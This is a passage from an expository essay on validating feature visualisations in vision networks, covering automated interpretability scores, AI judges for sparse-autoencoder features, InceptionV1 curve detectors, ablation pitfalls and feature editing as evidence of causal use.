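The nine-network study cost more than $12,000 and still sampled only a few units per network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Write E⁺ for the strongly activating references, E⁻ for the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of references. For a pair with a strongly activating photograph q⁺ and a weakly activating one q⁻, the program calculates

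Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs.

Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ⁺ is 0.20, Δ⁻ is −0.05 and the difference is 0.25. The program presumably divides this difference by α, which the paper gives as 0.16, and the result is p = 0.83. Multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above about 0.65, and the published scores reach 0.99.

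With photographs as references, the scores correlated with those of people at 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data limited the correlation for individual units to 0.82. They then selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and tested them on 236 new people. As the scores had predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder.

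The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). In an exploratory test, the directions found by two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better overall than the original units. Other autoencoders might do better, but researchers can't assume that a direction's picture will be easier to use just because an autoencoder found the direction.

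The score measures how much the references look like the correct photograph. Even an untrained network scores above 50%, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The dog-and-ball channel would score very well too, but we still wouldn't know which of the two it detects. Most of the validation also used photographs as references, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that other kinds of reference may need different settings. A low score for a feature visualisation could just mean that DreamSim rates a synthetic texture as unlike a photograph.

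Other researchers score a unit's examples without setting a prediction task. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a "clarity" measure for how easily people can see a common theme in the examples and a "polysemanticity" measure for whether the examples have several themes. The researchers ran user studies to compare such measures with people's perception. A clear theme is useful to an interpreter, but random directions in BERT also produced clear themes.

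For language models, AI judges now do most of this testing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a sparse autoencoder's features. A language model writes a description of the feature from texts that activate it, and researchers score the description by how well it supports predictions about other texts. OpenAI introduced a version using GPT-4 in 2023, and a later system from the research organisation EleutherAI cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

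*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes one protocol in which the judge rates each word or word part from 0 (nothing to do with the description) to 9 (the strongest possible instance). The paper is about shortcuts in the data used for such scoring. An AI judge needs the same control as a person. If it predicts just as well with a blank description, or with one written for a different feature, the original description isn't helping it predict.

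Someone could apply this procedure to feature visualisations by having a model describe the picture and a judge predict the unit's activations from the description. If the predictions were inaccurate, the cause might be the picture, the description or the judge.

### Inaccurate or hard to read

If people predict no better with a picture than without one, the picture may be inaccurate, or accurate but hard to read. The invented unit with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 has an accurate picture that nobody can read. With the image's norm fixed, the picture is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. A program can rank any two photographs correctly by multiplying each one by the picture, number by number, and adding up the results, but a person sees only speckle and scores 50%.

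The feather unit with a picture of a donut is the opposite case. Everyone can recognise the donut, but anyone who uses the picture to choose between a feather and a donut will be wrong. Over many such pairs, they would score well below 50%. But if the pairs show neither, they have to guess and score about 50%, like people shown speckle.

The pattern of answers can help show whether a picture misled people or they couldn't read it. People misled by a legible picture should tend to choose the same wrong photograph, while people who can't read a picture should disagree with one another. In the covered-photograph experiment, people who saw synthesised images agreed relatively little, which suggests that difficulty reading the images was part of the problem. Scores for one channel were clearly below 50%, but for most channels the groups' scores were close together, so the synthesised images were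 probably not what misled people.

Feedback from participants in Borowski and colleagues' study also suggests that the pictures are hard to read. Some found them exhausting to interpret, and ratings of how intuitive they were varied widely for the same channel. The finding that experts did no better is consistent with this, because knowing how networks work doesn't teach someone to read these pictures, just as knowing how an X-ray machine works doesn't teach someone to find a fracture.

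Reading difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the nine-network study, the program kept only pictures that activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs did, so the pictures did show what can strongly activate it. They may be a less accurate guide to how the unit responds to photographs, because the two kinds of image activated much of the network differently in the comparison of processing paths. The sharp drop at the 99th percentile, even with photographs as references, also suggests that extreme examples of any kind are a poor guide to more ordinary ones.

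Training could show how much of people's failure to predict the unit comes from misreading the pictures. Researchers could give people several hundred practice trials with feedback and then test them on new units. If their scores rose, the pictures must have contained information that untrained people had missed. Researchers could also train a program to predict activations from pictures and test it on new units. Success would show that the pictures contain the information. Failure would be weaker evidence that they don't, because a better program might find it.

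Someone with a single picture, such as the fur texture for channel 143, can run a smaller test with three groups of people. One group sees the picture, another sees no picture, and the third sees a picture of a different channel from the same layer. The third group shows whether any legible picture would change people's answers. The pairs of photographs should come from the whole range of activations and include some that separate fur from dogs, such as a cat beside a hairless dog. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the test needs about 80 independent answers per group to detect a rise from 60% to 80%, and about 740 to detect a rise from 60% to 67%, the benefit in the covered-photograph experiment.

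## Testing whether the network uses the feature

Someone who can predict a unit's activation for any photograph may still not know what the network does with it. To claim that the output depends on the information the unit carries, researchers therefore need evidence about what happens after the unit responds. They get this evidence by removing or changing the unit, reading the weights around it, and predicting, before they make a change, how it will affect later units.

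### What a removal can show

Researchers usually remove, or ablate, a unit by replacing its activation with a constant, and the choice of constant affects the result. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for photographs with fur and 4 for the rest, and the network adds this number to its "dog" score. Setting the unit to 0 lowers the score by 5 for photographs with fur and by 4 for the others, so most of the drop has nothing to do with fur. A researcher who tested only photographs with fur could therefore overestimate how much the score depends on it. If half the photographs show fur, the unit's average output is 4.5. Setting the unit to that average lowers the score by 0.5 for photographs with fur and raises it by 0.5 for the others. These smaller changes are the effect of removing the unit's information about fur.

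Removing a unit can also fail to show that the network uses it. If two units respond to fur and the dog score depends on whichever activation is higher, removing either unit alone can leave the score unchanged, even though removing both would change it.

A researcher can also change the unit's activation instead of removing the unit. For example, they can run the network on the teapot but raise the unit's activation from 4 to 5, its value for a dog. If the dog score rises by 1, the network is using the difference between 4 and 5. Unlike setting the unit to 0, this keeps its activation within the normal range.

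### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten channels in the second of InceptionV1's nine main blocks. The channels respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They chose curves partly to persuade sceptics, because most researchers already accept that networks detect edges, curves are a modest step beyond edges, and anyone can draw artificial curves.

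*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four concern the units' responses, and three concern the weights connecting them to other units.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it counts against | Assumption about the picture it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated visualisations | The unit responds about equally to several unrelated things | One picture shows the unit's main preference |
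| Photographs from every activation level | The unit behaves differently when it is less active | The strongest response is typical of the others |
| Drawn curves | The unit responds to something that accompanies curves, such as clocks | "Curve" is the right name for what the picture shows |
| Rotation | The ten units respond to different things that look alike | The orientation in the picture comes from the unit |
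| Weights into the unit | The unit has a second strong source of activation | The pictured pattern is what the unit computes |
| Weights out of the unit | Later layers ignore the unit | The network uses what the picture shows |
| Hand-built replacement | The researchers' account of the weights merely sounds plausible | The name and the account leave out little that matters |

Every search on these channels produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety. They regard this as evidence that curves cause the activation, because the search adds only what raises it. This is true of the synthesised image, as far as the regularisers allow, but it doesn't show that curves are what activates the units in photographs. Even these pictures, which are the best studied, can't be fully interpreted. They also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers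 call "combing". The researchers offer several explanations, such as the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but prefer none of them.

### Photographs and drawings

The researchers did the most laborious checks on one channel, number 379. Its values average about −200 over ImageNet before the network sets negative values to zero, and it is active in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most contain curves like the one in its feature visualisation. Curves that are too flat, tilted or interrupted activate it more weakly. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

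Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, and the labels matched the activations well. Curves dominate the strong activations, but these are very rare, so the researchers weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency. For example, if a unit's activation is 1 nine times and 10 once, the strong response is 10% of the cases but 53% of the total output (10/19). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of channel 379's output.

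The remaining 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The researchers attributed this to labelling errors and noise. After labelling hundreds of images, he was seeing after-images and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. To find curves he had missed, the researchers looked at which units in the previous layer had raised or lowered the channel's activation. A unit with an activation of 5 and a weight of 2, for example, raises it by 10. They then synthesised an image for each combination of units, and many of these images showed faint curves.

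This check is not very independent. The units that contribute most are mainly line and curve detectors, so the synthesised images would tend to show curves whatever was in the photograph. A second person labelling enlarged photographs would provide better evidence. The claim that the channel has no second function is currently less well supported than the claim that curves activate it strongly.

It is also hard to say how many curves the channel misses. About 8,900 of 10,000 images leave it inactive. If Cammarata mistakenly labelled 1% of those as curves, that would add 89 supposed misses, possibly far more than the number of strong responses. The researchers left out the usual chart of hits and misses for this reason.

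Many of the photographs that most strongly activate channel 379 show clocks. To test whether the channel responds to curves without clocks, the researchers drew curves with different orientations and radii. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the most effective ones matched the orientation and curvature in the feature visualisation. Colour and filling made little difference.

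The researchers also drew angles, because a unit that responds to any edge pointing the right way should respond to angles too. The angles most like the preferred curve activated the unit most, and rounding the corner raised the activation further. However, changes to a drawing that a person can barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the ten channels, that channel's activation fell and the next channel's rose. They concluded that the channels detect rotated versions of the same thing and together cover every orientation. Their chart has two large gaps and some smaller ones, which they explain partly by other channels that respond to two orientations at once. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to these early layers and found directions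 that match the known curve detectors, as well as others that fill gaps and that someone visualising only single channels would have missed.

### Weights and a hand-built replacement

A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layers before it. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one form a 5-by-5 grid. When the two detectors respond most to similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for short curves at each point along a longer one. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative, which is consistent with the negative activations that opposing curves produced.

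This explains how the unit comes to respond to curves, which photographs alone could not do. But *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't understand. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects more generally that researchers who concentrate on a few chosen weights ignore every other connection into the unit. A hundred weights of 0.02 can together contribute twice as much as a single weight of 1. The paper proposes removing connections automatically and measuring how well the unit's behaviour is preserved.

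The units in the next block that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights connect them as one would expect. This is the first of the seven arguments that bears directly on the claim that the network uses the feature. It shows that the next layer receives information about curves, but not how much the final answer depends on it. The later units were also named partly from their own feature visualisations, so a mistake in interpreting those could make the connections look more sensible than they are.

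Cammarata and co-authors set all the weights of a small artificial circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how the curve detectors work. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units and the originals give similar activations on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units match the originals less well when colours and textures vary. The similarity is unlikely to be luck, because a badly mistaken account of the weights would probably produce units that behave differently.

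Matching activations still says nothing about use. For that, the artificial units have to do the originals' job inside the network. Neel Nanda reports in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that the researchers did insert their hand-coded neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He puts the size of the circuit at roughly 50,000 parameters. How much this shows depends on what the network loses without the curve detectors:

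recovery = (accuracy with replacements − accuracy without the units) / (original accuracy − accuracy without the units)

If accuracy is 70% originally, 68% without the units and 69.5% with replacements, the replacements recover 75% of the lost accuracy. If removing the units lowers accuracy only to 69.9%, nearly full accuracy with replacements would be unremarkable, since the network barely relies on those units.

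The curve detectors are a success for feature visualisation. Cammarata and colleagues had expected the work to take a week, and say that they understood the basics at first glance. However, they chose these units because they were well suited to study: they detect a simple shape and are only a few layers from the image. In the next block, one channel looked like a curve detector with confusing extra responses, but photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The success with curve detectors is therefore little reason to trust first impressions of units deeper in the network.

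### Editing a feature after visualising it

For deeper units it is often easier to intervene than to draw test images or read weights. Flovik visualised and then edited directions found by a sparse autoencoder, including the one whose picture had a golf ball's dimples. The directions were in the last layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, and the edit permanently changes the weights:

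w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of activation j in the score for class i, cⱼ is the contribution of the chosen direction to activation j, and α is the strength of the edit. A minus sign suppresses the direction and a plus sign enhances it. If α is 1 and cⱼ is 0.5, suppression halves the weight. If cⱼ is 0, the weight stays the same.

Flovik tried this on a photograph showing both a church and a golf ball, which the network had classified as a church. Suppressing the main church direction or enhancing the golf-ball direction changed the answer to "golf ball". On the test set, suppressing the church direction reduced the network's accuracy on churches to near zero and had little effect on the other classes. Enhancing the golf-ball direction kept its accuracy on golf balls near perfect. The suppression results were consistent across ten autoencoders with different starting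 values, and were similar in a vision transformer. In a test with a hundred classes, the edits disturbed the other classes more, though the effect was still limited.

Another direction responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing and enhancing it revealed effects that a picture of a tower would not have shown. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and slightly raised it on chain saws, while enhancing it did the reverse, so tower-like shapes seem to make the network less likely to predict a chain saw. Suppressing it hardly affected accuracy on churches, probably because the network can also recognise them by their steeples and stained glass.

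Flovik also measured how strong an edit has to be to bring a class score to zero, excluding the constant that the network adds to each class score. Suppose two activations contribute 6 and 4 to a score of 10, and their values of |cⱼ| are 0.8 and 0.5. At α = 1, the score is 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.2, and it reaches zero at α = 2. The network's answer can change well before that, as soon as another class has a higher score. Reaching zero at a low α indicates that the class relies heavily on the edited direction.

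These edits are much stronger evidence that the network uses the directions than that the directions' names are correct. Flovik picked each class's main direction because it was strongly and consistently active for that class, and only a single weighted sum separates the layer from the output, so a large effect was likely. The edit also weakens any other direction that shares the same activations. Accuracy on golf balls would fall whether the direction carried information about dimples, roundness or grass. One could test whether the dimples matter by comparing the edit's effect on smooth and dimpled versions of the same balls.

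### Selective units that matter little

Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 warning was partly about whether the network uses the feature. When a unit's visualisation shows a dog's face, it is natural to say that the network uses that unit to recognise dogs, even if nobody has tested the network without it. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

The curve-detector researchers shared much of this ideal. *Zoom In* argues for studying networks the way natural scientists study organisms, by making claims that could turn out false. If researchers understand a group of neurons and the weights between them, they should be able to predict what will change when they edit those weights. The two sides differ more over what to believe before anyone runs such a test. Cammarata and colleagues regard a feature visualisation together with dataset examples as strong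 evidence of what a neuron does. That may be fair for a claim about what the neuron responds to, but neither the visualisation nor the dataset examples involve any layer after the neuron.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2018 in which Morcos and several co-authors found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance to the network's performance. A legible picture of a highly selective unit is therefore no reason to think that the unit matters. But the paper also cites a 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, who found units with recognisable meanings and showed that manipulating them affected the network's behaviour.

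The two findings are compatible, because Morcos and his co-authors studied the general relation between selectivity and importance, while Bau and colleagues showed that particular interpretable units have effects. The choice of measurement could also hide an effect. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class from 80% to 30%. In a network with 1000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A researcher who recorded only overall accuracy would conclude that the unit hardly matters and miss its large effect on that class. Someone testing a dog-face detector should therefore predict beforehand which classes will lose accuracy, and report the effect on those classes separately.

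### From a measured effect to a causal role

Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring mechanisms from observations like these. They compare interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers also began with single neurons that respond selectively and then had to work out what such neurons explain.

They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it. For example, the unit with activations of 4 and 5 can seem more or less important depending on whether researchers remove it by setting it to 0 or to its average. They note that experiments which copy activations from one input to another can also produce different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and which output they score.

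It makes sense to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read the task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. Finding a selective unit therefore doesn't show that the computation takes place there. When a unit has a clear visualisation, it is still worth checking whether the rest of the layer carries the same information, and whether a combination of units explains the behaviour better.

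A unit may carry information that the network does not use. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models similarly encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their task does not require. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher can change that information and see whether later stages change as predicted.

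If the output does change, the researcher has shown that the unit is causally relevant, but still has to show its causal role, meaning what it does for the computation. Suppose removing channel 143 lowers the scores for dogs. The channel might supply evidence of fur, or it might help later units find the outline of an animal against its background, and either would explain the drop. If it supplies evidence of fur, raising its activation over the body of a hairless dog should raise the scores of furry breeds. If it helps find outlines, raising its activation should matter mainly near the animal's edge and should affect later units that respond to boundaries.

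The rest of the network can also compensate for a removed unit. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024, as Hu and colleagues report, that when they removed attention heads (parts of a transformer that pass information between positions), later parts made up for some of the loss, by an amount that varied from input to input. An invented example shows how this distorts a measurement. Let a be the activation of a fur unit, and let a backup unit become active only when a is low:

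b = 0.8 × max(0, 3 − a)

dog score = a + b

For a furry dog, a is 3, b is 0 and the score is 3. When a researcher sets a to 0, b rises to 2.4 and the score falls by only 0.6. If the researcher also holds b at 0, the score falls by the full 3. The original score came entirely from the fur unit, but the network could have managed nearly as well without it. A researcher who claims that a network uses a unit should therefore specify whether they mean that the network relies on the unit in normal operation or that it could not do without it.

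Removing a unit can also lead the interpreter to overstate its contribution. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was larger than the region's own contribution. Setting a unit in an artificial network to a value it never normally takes can also disturb later layers, although the network does not recover unless someone retrains it.

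Removing one part at a time is an especially poor way to show how several parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one hemisphere of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to act. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

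*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a related result for CLIP. The researchers kept only the features in a circuit they had identified and ablated the rest by adding noise. The circuit alone did about as badly as a random one of the same size. They then restored other features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% of them brought the target score back to 0.50 of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 0.98, while the control conditions stayed below 0.25. When they swapped the circuit for a random one, restoring other features didn't help. The circuit seems to be necessary, but it isn't sufficient by itself, so a picture of each of its features would still leave out part of the explanation.

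Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under other conditions to see what stays the same and whether the original unit was the right one to study. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a detector for the upper half of a curve in a vision transformer, and finds that the network builds it from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. InceptionV1, which has a very different design, builds curve detectors in much the same way. Unlike a claim about channel 379, which concerns one trained network, the claim that networks build curves from lines can be tested on any network.
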